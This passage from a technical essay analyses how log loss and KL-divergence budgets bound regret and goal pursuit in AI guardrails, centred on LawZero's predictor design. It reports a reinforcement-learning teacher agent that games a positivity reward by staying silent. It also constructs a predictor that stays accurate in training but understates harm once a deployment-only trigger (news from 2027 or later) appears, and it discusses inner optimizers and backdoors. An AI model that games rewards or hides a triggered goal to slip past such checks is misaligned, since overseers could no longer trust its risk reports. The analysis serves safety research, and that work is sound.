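The same bound applies to the difference between the payoffs of two actions. If a wrong forecast makes the worse action look better, the true gap between their expected payoffs is at most the range of that difference times the total variation distance. This gap is the regret, the amount someone expects to lose by acting on the reported probabilities instead of the correct ones. Since the average total variation distance is at most √(ε/2), the average regret is at most R · √(ε/2), where R is now the range of the difference. A low average excess loss therefore keeps the average regret small when R is modest, whatever the forecasts are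 used for.

### A guardrail with a 1 percent threshold

A guardrail might block any action with a predicted risk of harm above 1 percent. That threshold makes sense if a harm costs $99 million and blocking a harmless action costs $1 million, because the expected costs of allowing and blocking are then equal at a risk of 1 percent. If the correct risk is 2 percent but the predictor gives 0.9 percent, the guardrail allows the action at an expected cost of $1.98 million, when blocking it would have had an expected cost of $0.98 million. The regret is $1 million, although the error adds only 0.005 nats to the loss on that query.

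The next table gives the same calculation for other risks. In every row, the predictor reports 0.9 percent and the action goes through.

| Correct risk | Excess loss on the query (nats) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.0002 | $0.1 million |
| 2% | 0.0050 | $1 million |
| 5% | 0.046 | $4 million |
| 10% | 0.15 | $9 million |
| 50% | 1.67 | $49 million |

Regret grows in proportion to the distance between the correct risk and the threshold, but excess loss grows faster. Errors near the threshold therefore cause the most regret per nat of excess loss, about $480 million in the first row and $29 million in the last. These errors can also be common. A predictor with an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats could report 0.9 percent when the correct risk is 2 percent on one query in 50, if it answered every other query perfectly.

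For these costs, an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats allows an average regret of at most about $144,000 per query. The worst case occurs when the true risk is 1.14 percent on every query and the predictor always reports just under 1 percent.

This is much less reassuring when the stakes are larger. If the harm would cost $99 billion, the sensible threshold falls to about one in 100,000, and the same excess loss allows an average regret of about $7 million per query. The regret is unbounded if the cost of the harm is.

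### Log loss as a weighted sum of regrets

An identity explains why log loss penalizes these reversals so lightly. The proof of Pinsker's inequality used the derivative of kl(p‖x) with respect to the report x, which is (x − p)/(x(1 − x)). Writing c for x and integrating from the correct probability p to the reported probability q gives

kl(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1 − c)) dc, over all c between p and q

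Here c can be read as a user's decision threshold. If the user's losses are scaled so that a needless block has a loss of c and a harm has a loss of 1 − c, blocking is the better choice whenever the risk is above c. The report leads to the wrong choice if c lies between p and q, with a regret of |p − c|, and the regret is zero otherwise. The excess log loss is therefore the sum of these regrets over all possible thresholds, each weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)).

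In the guardrail example, users with thresholds between 0.9 and 2 percent account for all of the 0.005 nats, and those with thresholds between 0.95 and 1.05 percent account for about 0.001. A single threshold is one point in the integral and contributes nothing, so a predictor can reverse one particular user's decision while adding almost nothing to the loss. Reporting 0.99 percent for a true risk of 1.01 percent reverses the guardrail's decision and adds 0.000002 nats.

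The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that other scores have the same structure. According to the summary in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, provided that users set their thresholds to suit their costs. The scores differ in how they weight the thresholds, and by the formulas in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), these weights equal the sensitivities to small errors given earlier. Log loss therefore has a weight of 101 at a threshold of 1 percent and 4 at a threshold of 50 percent, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

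*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes such a weight function as a "knob" for choosing what to measure. A developer who knew that a guardrail would block at 1 percent could put all the weight there, but reports on the same side of 1 percent would then all get the same score. As with clipped scores, the optimum would no longer be unique. Adding weight near 1 percent to ordinary log loss avoids this problem, because every threshold still has some weight. This approach helps only if the developer knows the threshold in advance.

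### Forecasts for users with unknown stakes

Forecasters often don't know who will use their forecasts or what is at stake for those users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a good score isn't enough in this situation. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster announces either 0 or 100 percent each day and is right 80 percent of the time. Their average Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent every day.

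A gambler must bet every day on either rain or dry weather. A bet on rain wins 90 cents if it rains and loses 10 cents if it doesn't. A bet on dry weather wins 10 cents if it stays dry and loses 90 cents if it rains. The gambler should therefore bet on rain whenever its chance is above 10 percent. A gambler who relies on the constant forecast of 50 percent always bets on rain and makes 40 cents a day on average, compared with 30 cents for one who follows the better-scoring forecaster.

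Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has this problem. Log loss is unbounded, but a similar example shows the same problem. If the forecaster predicts 5 and 95 percent instead of 0 and 100, the gambler places the same bets, and the average log loss is 0.640, compared with 0.693 for the constant forecast. This is still far from optimal, since predicting 20 and 80 percent would lower the loss to 0.500. The example is consistent with the bound on regret, which depends on how close a forecaster is to the optimum, not on whether it has a lower loss than another forecaster.

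The proposed remedy is a different measure, the U-calibration error. It compares the forecasts with a constant forecast of the event's overall frequency under every bounded proper score, and takes the worst result. If this error is small, everyone with bounded stakes does nearly as well by trusting the forecasts as by always acting on the overall frequency. Conversely, that guarantee holds only if the error is small. For yes-or-no events, checking only the scores with a single threshold gives the error to within a factor of two.

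Ordinary calibration means, for example, that it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. It provides the same protection but is harder to achieve. When an adversary picks the weather, Kleinberg and colleagues' method can keep the total U-calibration error over T days to roughly √T, but no method can keep the total calibration error below roughly T to the power 0.528.

The overall frequency is a very weak standard for a guardrail. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a predictor that reports a risk of 0.001 percent for every action has a U-calibration error of zero, but a guardrail that relies on it never blocks anything.

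In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call a predictor decision calibrated for a set of users if the average loss calculated from its predictions equals the average loss users actually suffer. The two must be equal for each user's loss function under every decision rule that suits someone in the set. Users therefore know in advance how much they will lose on average, and they can't do better by adopting the decision rule of someone else in the set.

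Full calibration can require an enormous amount of data when there are many possible outcomes, because the number of distinct forecasts grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Decision calibration, introduced by Zhao and colleagues, needs less data because it limits how many actions each user chooses among, and it improved decisions based on photographs of skin lesions. Computation may still be an obstacle, since *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the method is computationally inefficient.

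Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration guarantees nothing about individual decisions. Suppose a guardrail allows 1,000 actions, each with a reported risk of 0.2 percent. The reported risk is correct on average even if two of those actions are certain to cause harm and the other 998 are harmless.

### LawZero's guardrail rule

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty* doesn't use a fixed limit on the probability of harm. For a harm H that the designers have specified, the predictor estimates its probability twice, once on the assumption that the system releases its answer and once on the assumption that it withholds it. The rule compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

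Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Bengio and colleagues count negative values of Δ as zero, and the system withholds the answer if Δ is at least a chosen threshold α. The comparison with silence keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer because of a danger that exists anyway. It also relies on silence being the safe choice, which may be wrong if someone is asking how to treat a poisoning.

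When a risk is small, the change in its log-odds depends almost entirely on the ratio of the new risk to the old one. Doubling a small risk raises its log-odds by about 0.69, whether the risk goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from one to two in a million. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises the log-odds by only 0.04. With α = 0.5, the rule would block an answer that raises the risk from one to two in a million but allow one that raises it from 50 to 51 percent, though the second adds 10,000 times as much probability of harm.

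The rule is strict about small risks, but log loss penalizes errors in estimating them only slightly. Suppose that releasing an answer doubles the risk from r to 2r, and the predictor reports r in both cases. Δ is then zero, so the rule allows the release, while the error adds only about 0.39 · r to the loss on the release query. This is 0.0004 nats when r is 0.1 percent and 0.0000004 nats when r is one in a million.

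Answers that each pass the test can also add up to a serious risk. If 100 releases each raise the log-odds by 0.05 and the increases simply add, a risk of 0.1 percent becomes 13 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing that limit among the releases, but this requires a rule for how the increases combine, and they leave that rule to the designers of a specific system.

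### How much a safety margin helps

To allow for errors in the predictor, Bengio and colleagues propose safety margins of the kind described earlier. Under their Claim 4.18, the margin is δ, a bound on the predictor's error. If the limit is 1 percent and δ is 0.2 percentage points, a guardrail should allow only actions with a reported risk below 0.8 percent, so it would block the action reported at 0.9 percent.

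This works only if δ is at least as large as the actual error. In the guardrail example, the predictor was off by 1.1 percentage points. A margin that large exceeds the 1 percent limit, so the guardrail would block everything.

A margin based on the excess loss can be narrower, because near zero the same excess loss allows a smaller error in percentage points. The second column of this table gives the highest reported risk q that still guarantees the correct risk is at most 1 percent, found by solving kl(0.01‖q) for q. The last column assumes an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats and uses Markov's inequality.

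| Excess loss on this query, at most (nats) | Highest safe report | Share of queries that may exceed this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.87% | up to 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | up to 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | up to 1% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 6 million | up to 0.1% |

If the developer knows that the excess loss on a particular query is at most 0.001 nats, the guardrail only needs to block actions with a reported risk above 0.62 percent. But the developer knows at best the average excess loss over all queries. To cover 99.9 percent of queries from that average alone, the guardrail would have to block every action with a reported risk above one in 6 million, which would make it useless for most purposes. Even then, one query in 1,000 could have a larger error.

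Claim 4.18 has the same gap. It assumes the error is at most δ except with a small probability β, which shrinks as compute increases, so a dangerous query could be among the exceptions.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error in an earlier version of the guardrail, which rejects an action if it finds any single theory for which the joint probability that the theory is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. If the predictor has the right theories but slightly wrong probabilities, developers can measure the errors during training and put confidence intervals around its estimates. If the predictor gives weight to a false theory, the guardrail may reject a safe action, which is a tolerable mistake. The serious danger is a plausible theory that the predictor has missed. Sampling from the predictor won't reveal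 the omission, because it almost never generates a theory to which it gives almost no probability. A confidence interval based on those samples could therefore be narrow and wrong. Bengio proposes searching more widely for theories during training and making sure that the predictor considers every theory in the scientific literature.

### Answers that flip in compressed models

Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for instance by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Compression slightly changes the model's probabilities, so researchers can use it to measure how often small shifts reverse real choices. These shifts are relative to the original model's probabilities, not the correct ones.

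Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization schemes on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips were most common when the model's two best options had similar probabilities. The original model was more often wrong on those questions, so many flips corrected wrong answers and overall accuracy hardly changed. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 5 percent of the right answers and 13 percent of the wrong ones changed.

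*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) confirms the pattern on a larger scale, with 1,707 comparisons, each between a model and its compressed version on one test. The models had 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

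Singh also compressed one 7-billion-parameter model with two different methods and gave both versions 1,000 math problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points, but on almost 18 percent of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the sample of text used to tune the compression reversed the ranking of the two methods.

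Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals on the same text, counting a flip whenever the most likely next token differed. The share of flips was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. At a distance of 0.02, for example, the most likely token changed about 2 percent of the time.

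The relation between flips and KL divergence was much less steady. Flips grew roughly as the square root of the divergence, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and kinds of text. At 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3 and 5.7 percent of choices would change. Most of the variation arises because the divergence is averaged over tokens. In worked math solutions, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same average produces fewer flips than in ordinary prose.

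Almeida Felicio also proves that wherever the most likely token changes, the total variation distance must be at least half the gap between the original model's two highest probabilities. This is because the original top token's loss of probability and the new one's gain must together close the gap, and neither can be larger than the total variation distance. If the two probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, a change requires a distance of at least 0.1. Combined with the average distance, this bound limits how many top tokens can change, but compression typically produced only about 16 percent of the changes the limit allows. The observed ratio is near one because compression disturbs a model much as random noise does, so the ratio need not hold for errors concentrated on close decisions.

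Some flips happen without compression, such as those caused by restarting a model, changing the software that runs it or processing queries in different batches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond these.

The number of flips also poorly predicts their effect on accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of deleting connections from a model with 4 billion parameters. Both produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on math problems and nearly the same share of flips, but one lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

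## How much goal pursuit fits inside a small divergence budget?

A system with a goal could use any allowed divergence to make its preferred outcomes more likely. Suppose the system samples its answers or actions from a policy π, which gives each option a probability. (Earlier formulas used π for the query distribution.) A reference policy π₀ describes acceptable behavior, such as that of a trusted person, and the system may adopt any π with KL(π‖π₀) ≤ ε. The system's goal assigns a utility u to each outcome.

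If u always lies between 0 and 1, the earlier bound on changes in expected payoff, combined with Pinsker's inequality, gives

gain ≤ √(ε/2)

With a divergence budget of 0.01 nats, average utility can rise by at most 7.1 percent of the gap between the goal's worst and best outcomes.

Concentrating divergence on a few queries lowers the average shift, so a system would gain by saving its budget for those queries only if they mattered much more than the rest.

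### Utilities without a fixed range

Some goals, such as making money, have no natural maximum. The possible gain then depends on how often extreme utilities occur under π₀. Write ū for the average utility under π₀. The utility is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ, the average of exp(λ(u − ū)) under π₀ is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For such utilities, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the bound

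gain ≤ √(2σ²ε)

The proof uses a tilted policy T, which multiplies each probability in π₀ by exp(λu), for some positive λ, and rescales the results to add up to one. Writing out KL(π‖T), which can't be negative, and rearranging gives

λ · gain ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln(average of exp(λ(u − ū)) under π₀) ≤ ε + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2ε)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives the bound σ√(2ε). At ε = 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.14σ. Any utility between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so the bound is again √(ε/2). For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to ε.

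Tilting also gives the largest utility gain for a given divergence budget. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that a tilted policy gains exactly 1/λ times the sum of KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π). The paper describes the square-root bound as unachievable, but a normally distributed utility achieves it, with the two divergences equal and a gain of exactly √(2σ²ε).

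A simple method, best-of-N sampling, can get close to this optimum. It draws N answers from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest utility, which makes it diverge from π₀ by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, or 1.4 nats for N = 10. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts and on responding safely to harmful prompts, with N up to 10,000, and it came close to the theoretical limit throughout. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gained much less for the same divergence.

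A developer who suspects a particular goal can also estimate the largest gain that a given divergence budget allows, using only samples from the reference policy, typically fewer than 1,000 per query. But 1,000 samples will almost never include a one-in-a-million outcome, so the estimate would miss any gain from making such an outcome more likely.

### Rare events

Suppose the goal is to bring about one event, with a utility of 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The two-outcome divergence then gives a sharper limit than Pinsker's inequality. A budget of 0.01 nats can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to about 1 in 640, an increase of nearly 1,600 times:

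| Chance of the event under π₀ | Highest chance with 0.01 nats | Highest chance with 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 680 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 640 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 147,000 |

Raising an event's chance from r to a much larger q takes about q · (ln(q/r) − 1) nats. The original chance r enters only through its logarithm, so an event's rarity under π₀ does little to limit the chance it can reach. With 0.01 nats, the second and fourth rows show that making an event a million times rarer under π₀ only reduces the chance it can reach to a third. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

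### Heavy tails

A utility has a heavy tail under π₀ if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such a utility, for any target and any positive budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average utility above the target.

Suppose that under π₀ the utility exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, which makes its average 1.5. A policy could raise the chance of a utility above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of that threshold. Its divergence from π₀ would be 0.0003 nats, and the average utility would rise by about 15. Raising the chance of a utility above one billion from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻⁷ in the same way takes only 0.0000045 nats and raises the average by about 150. Shifting probability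 further into the tail can therefore produce a larger gain with less divergence. A light tail rules this out, because the gain shrinks to zero along with the divergence budget.

Kwa and colleagues studied errors in a reward meant to measure quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, a policy can earn an enormous reward within a tiny divergence budget even though its actual quality is no better than π₀'s. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

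Two open-source reward models showed no clear sign of heavy tails. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for text with an extreme reward found only very unlikely sequences. Producing the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. But heavy tails are common elsewhere, for example in financial returns. Developers can avoid the problem by capping a reward they design, but they can't cap a goal a system acquired by accident.

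### Training loss runs in the other direction

The limits so far concern KL(π‖π₀), in which the acting policy comes first. In log loss, the correct distribution comes first. If the system with a goal is the predictor itself, π is the distribution it reports and π₀ is the correct one, so a small excess loss limits KL(π₀‖π) instead. For utilities between 0 and 1, the gain is still at most √(ε/2), because total variation is the same in both directions. For particular events, the limits differ:

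| What a goal might do with 0.01 nats | Limit on KL(π‖π₀) | Limit on KL(π₀‖π), as in training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a one-in-a-million chance | to 1 in 640 | to 1 in 100 |
| Raise a chance of zero | not possible | to 1 in 100 |
| Lower a 0.5 percent chance | to zero | to 0.026 percent |

Training loss therefore constrains a goal less if the goal requires something unusual to happen than if it requires an outcome never to happen. These figures apply directly to a system that samples its answers, but a predictor that only reports a probability affects events through the people or rules that act on that probability.

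The reversal matters much more when the utility is unbounded. Mroueh shows that √(2σ²ε) also holds for KL(π₀‖π), but σ then describes the utility under π, the distribution the goal-directed system chooses. If the system puts 0.1 percent of its probability on an outcome with a utility of one million, the average utility rises by about 1,000 and the loss by only 0.001 nats, even if the outcome never occurs under π₀. A small excess loss therefore can't limit the gain from an unbounded goal, whether or not the utility has a heavy tail under the correct distribution.

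### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to shift it toward answers that earn a higher reward. To keep the model from drifting too far, they often penalize KL(π‖β), the divergence of the policy being trained, π, from the original imitator, β. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask whether a policy that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the person being imitated.

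Let τ be the person's policy. Training the imitator with log loss makes KL(τ‖β) small, and the penalty makes KL(π‖β) small, but neither limits KL(π‖τ). For example, suppose β and π are identical, and both match τ except that 0.5 percent of the time they take an action the person never takes. Then KL(τ‖β) is 0.005 nats and KL(π‖β) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, a Bayesian mixture of all the computer programs that could describe the person's behavior. A program of n bits has a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Let U be any utility function and E any event that has never happened before. When E happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible expected utility, and its divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is less than

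K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object or, for E, recognizes it. The constant c determines when a search for good policies stops, and d is a small constant.

The proof pairs every program in the mixture with an altered copy. The copy behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with high utility and follows it. The alteration adds at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum above, so each copy starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. Since E has never happened, a program and its copy have made identical predictions about everything the person did, so the ratio of their weights is the same however much data there has been. When E happens, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight is therefore on programs that predict the high-utility policy, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions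 at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it. The log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most Δ bits for every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is also at most Δ bits.

Δ is counted only once, however many actions follow. If Δ were 1,000 bits (693 nats), an agent that took a million actions would diverge by an average of only 0.0007 nats per action.

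More data about the person hardly helps. The bound depends on the data only through E, which has to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events never run out, because the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a round-numbered time step, such as the trillionth, is easy to describe however late it comes. An agent could imitate the person until then, using none of its divergence budget, and start to deviate when the event happens.

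This argument doesn't depend on excess loss, because the imitator is an exact Bayesian posterior and so has zero excess loss relative to that posterior. The imitator gives some probability to strange behavior in new situations because the data can't rule that behavior out. On its own, it would rarely act that way, but a reward-seeking agent can make the behavior its whole policy. Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous because the surest way to earn nearly the maximum reward may be to take control of the reward.

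Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. A second theorem shows that only actions optimal for the goal would then gain probability, even if the reference were the trusted person. A finite KL(π‖τ), by contrast, rules out every action the person would never take.

### A teacher who says nothing

The ideal imitator can't be computed, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. They set up 256-token conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A second model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own version of the teacher by at most 10 nats over a whole conversation in some runs, and 20 in others.

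The agents learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a conversation full of empty lines earned a steady reward. With a 20-nat budget, most of the divergence came in the agent's first few lines. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a 10-nat budget, it couldn't reliably keep the student silent, but it still used most of the budget trying.

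GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better:

| Comparison | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% |
| Original Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 22,026 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people who wrote those conversations than from the model that imitated them, as we would expect from the theorem.

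They also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. Total divergence is therefore a better guide to such behavior than divergence per token.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because its agent had learned too little. It shows that a simple behavior can require little divergence from an imitator. The theorem also needs the policies with the highest reward to be generally simple, which the experiment does not show. The smaller budget of 10 nats is still a thousand times the 0.01 nats used above, but an average of 0.01 nats per conversation would allow a 10-nat deviation in one conversation in 1,000.

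### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator ranks its candidate models of the person by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do. In one simulated case, the kept models' probabilities for an action ranged from 11 to 44 percent, so the imitator used 11 percent.

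If the true model of the person has a starting weight of w, it stays among the kept models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. KL(π‖imitator) is therefore at least as large as KL(π‖τ), so a policy within budget of the imitator is also within budget of the person. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the result, presents the result as a defense against goal-directed processes inside a learned model. A kept model with a hidden goal can lower an action's probability and make the imitator ask more questions, but it can't raise the probability above the person's.

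Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the imitator causes an event that the person would almost never cause. Let p be the chance that the person would cause it within t steps, and p′ the chance that the imitator causes it while the true model is still among those kept. Then

p′ ≤ A / [ln(A/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + A^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

where A = t² · s and s = (number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

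As p goes to zero, so does p′, but extremely slowly. Even in an easy case with two possible actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, p would have to be about 10^−99,400 to guarantee that p′ is at most 1 percent. In practice, the bound helps only with events that the person would essentially never cause.

The limit on questions is just as loose. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is at most s. In the easy case s is 120 million, so the imitator could ask on 10 percent of steps for 120 billion steps. Because α must be smaller than w, s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If w, the true model's starting weight, were 2^−100, s would exceed 10¹²⁰.

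The method did much better in a simulation than these bounds suggest. The imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million candidate models of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

A real system would face further obstacles. The true model has to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic when the model is of a human being, and designers have to guess its starting weight to set α. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out an important candidate.

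Keeping an AI system's behavior close to a person's also limits what it can achieve, a drawback Cohen and colleagues accept. Commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued about how serious this is. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results well beyond their own abilities, so they could reward a cure for malaria even if the steps toward it looked like nothing they would have done.

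*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation without an added reward-seeking agent. It replies to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one that the imitator might deceive its developers. This defense is compatible with the 2024 theorem, in which the danger comes from optimizing a policy against the imitator rather than from the imitator itself.

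## Could a goal-directed predictor keep near-optimal loss while deviating selectively?

The teacher that learned to stay silent was a separate agent, trained for reward against a predictor that had no goal. The predictor could also have a goal itself. Log loss doesn't rule this out, because a predictor can give correct probabilities on every query it is likely to meet in training and answer the rest in ways that serve its goal. Its loss would then be too close to the optimum for anyone to measure the difference. This shows only that such a predictor can exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

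### A construction

Start with the correct probabilities P. Choose a set T of queries and, for each query in T, a distribution G that serves the goal. Then define

Q(y|x) = P(y|x) if x is outside T, and G(y|x) if x is in T

For example, suppose a guardrail uses a predictor whose training data end in 2026. T contains every query that asks whether releasing a certain kind of software would cause harm and also mentions news from 2027 or later. The predictor reports a risk of one in a million on those queries and is right everywhere else. No training query can mention that news, so the excess loss in training is zero. Even if one training query in a billion fell into T and harm were certain on all of them, the excess loss β · ln(1/δ) would be only 0.000000014 nats.

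Such a predictor has to recognize the trigger, and mistaking a training query for the trigger can add a lot of loss. If it reports a one-in-a-million probability of harm on a training query where harm is certain, its loss on that query is 13.8 nats. To keep its average excess loss within 0.0001 nats, it can make that mistake on at most one training query in 138,000. On a harmless query, the same report is almost correct and adds almost no loss. A predictor that only ever understates harm can therefore use a crude recognizer, as long as few harmful training queries set it off.

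The trigger must be rare or absent in training but occur in use, and the answers must matter when it does. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so the predictor would have to make many coordinated errors or a very large one. They also design the predictor to keep no memory between queries, which blocks strategies that depend on memory. But a predictor can follow a fixed rule without memory, so if the same trigger appears in 10,000 queries, a single rule for recognizing it can produce 10,000 wrong answers that all err in the same direction.

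Finally, the predictor needs spare capacity. A finite network can't represent P exactly, and any capacity it uses for the recognizer and the goal is unavailable for prediction. The extra capacity needed may be small, because a predictor that can forecast how a strategist will behave, or what people will do with a forecast, already has much of what it needs to work out which answer would serve a goal.

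### Would a predictor have a goal to serve?

One argument that a predictor would become goal-directed is that prediction is hard, so a general predictor has to decide what to compute, such as which part of a query to examine and which line of reasoning to continue. Training favors decisions that improve accuracy, so a very capable predictor may come to choose its steps as a planner does. If it also knows that people act on its forecasts, it could improve its accuracy further by making the world more predictable or obtaining more computing power. On this view, self-preservation and acquiring resources would serve the goal of accuracy as they would any other goal.

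Bengio and colleagues reply that their training process never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The dataset is fixed, and developers are not allowed to choose between saved versions of the network by how well they did after deployment. A prediction that gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier would raise the loss, so training would discourage it.

This is a good reply to the worry about a predictor that manipulates people during training. It is weaker against a predictor that answers correctly until it detects deployment, because that predictor incurs no extra training loss. A skeptic can point out that the same is true of a predictor that, once it detects deployment, crashes or answers every query with a picture of a paperclip. Log loss doesn't distinguish between these predictors, so it gives no particular reason to expect the dangerous one. This objection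 bears on how probable a hidden goal is, but doesn't rule one out.

Another reply distinguishes predicting an agent from being one. The posterior may contain theories that include a malicious agent. If such a theory fits the data well, an honest predictor will predict the agent's harms and report a higher risk, which causes the guardrail to block more. A process in the network's parameters that produced falsely low estimates would depart from the posterior, and the training objective penalizes every such departure. Bengio and colleagues describe the coordinated pattern that a dangerous goal would require as "high-loss". How high the loss is depends on the weight given to the triggered queries. The guaranteed minimum weight for safety-relevant queries helps, but it applies to the whole group, and a trigger can select a tiny part of it.

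LawZero's design also includes an Explainer, which proposes statements in ordinary language that are relevant to a query. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and its answer can then depend on them. A hidden goal would have to show up in the statements or make their probabilities inconsistent, and training penalizes inconsistency. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and that an "inner optimizer", a learned process in its weights that pursues its own objective, might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

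Another objection is practical: a useful system must run experiments, call tools and gather information, so it will be an agent anyway. The proposed solution is to put those activities in ordinary code that people can read and audit. The predictor may use a tool's output as evidence, but its training must not teach it to steer the world through its tool calls. The safety argument would no longer apply if the predictor were trained on the results of its own interactions.

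### A game with a random trigger

Researchers have studied selective deviation mostly in a different setting, where an attacker plants it on purpose. They call it a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the problem into a game. The players know a class of functions that answer yes or no, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
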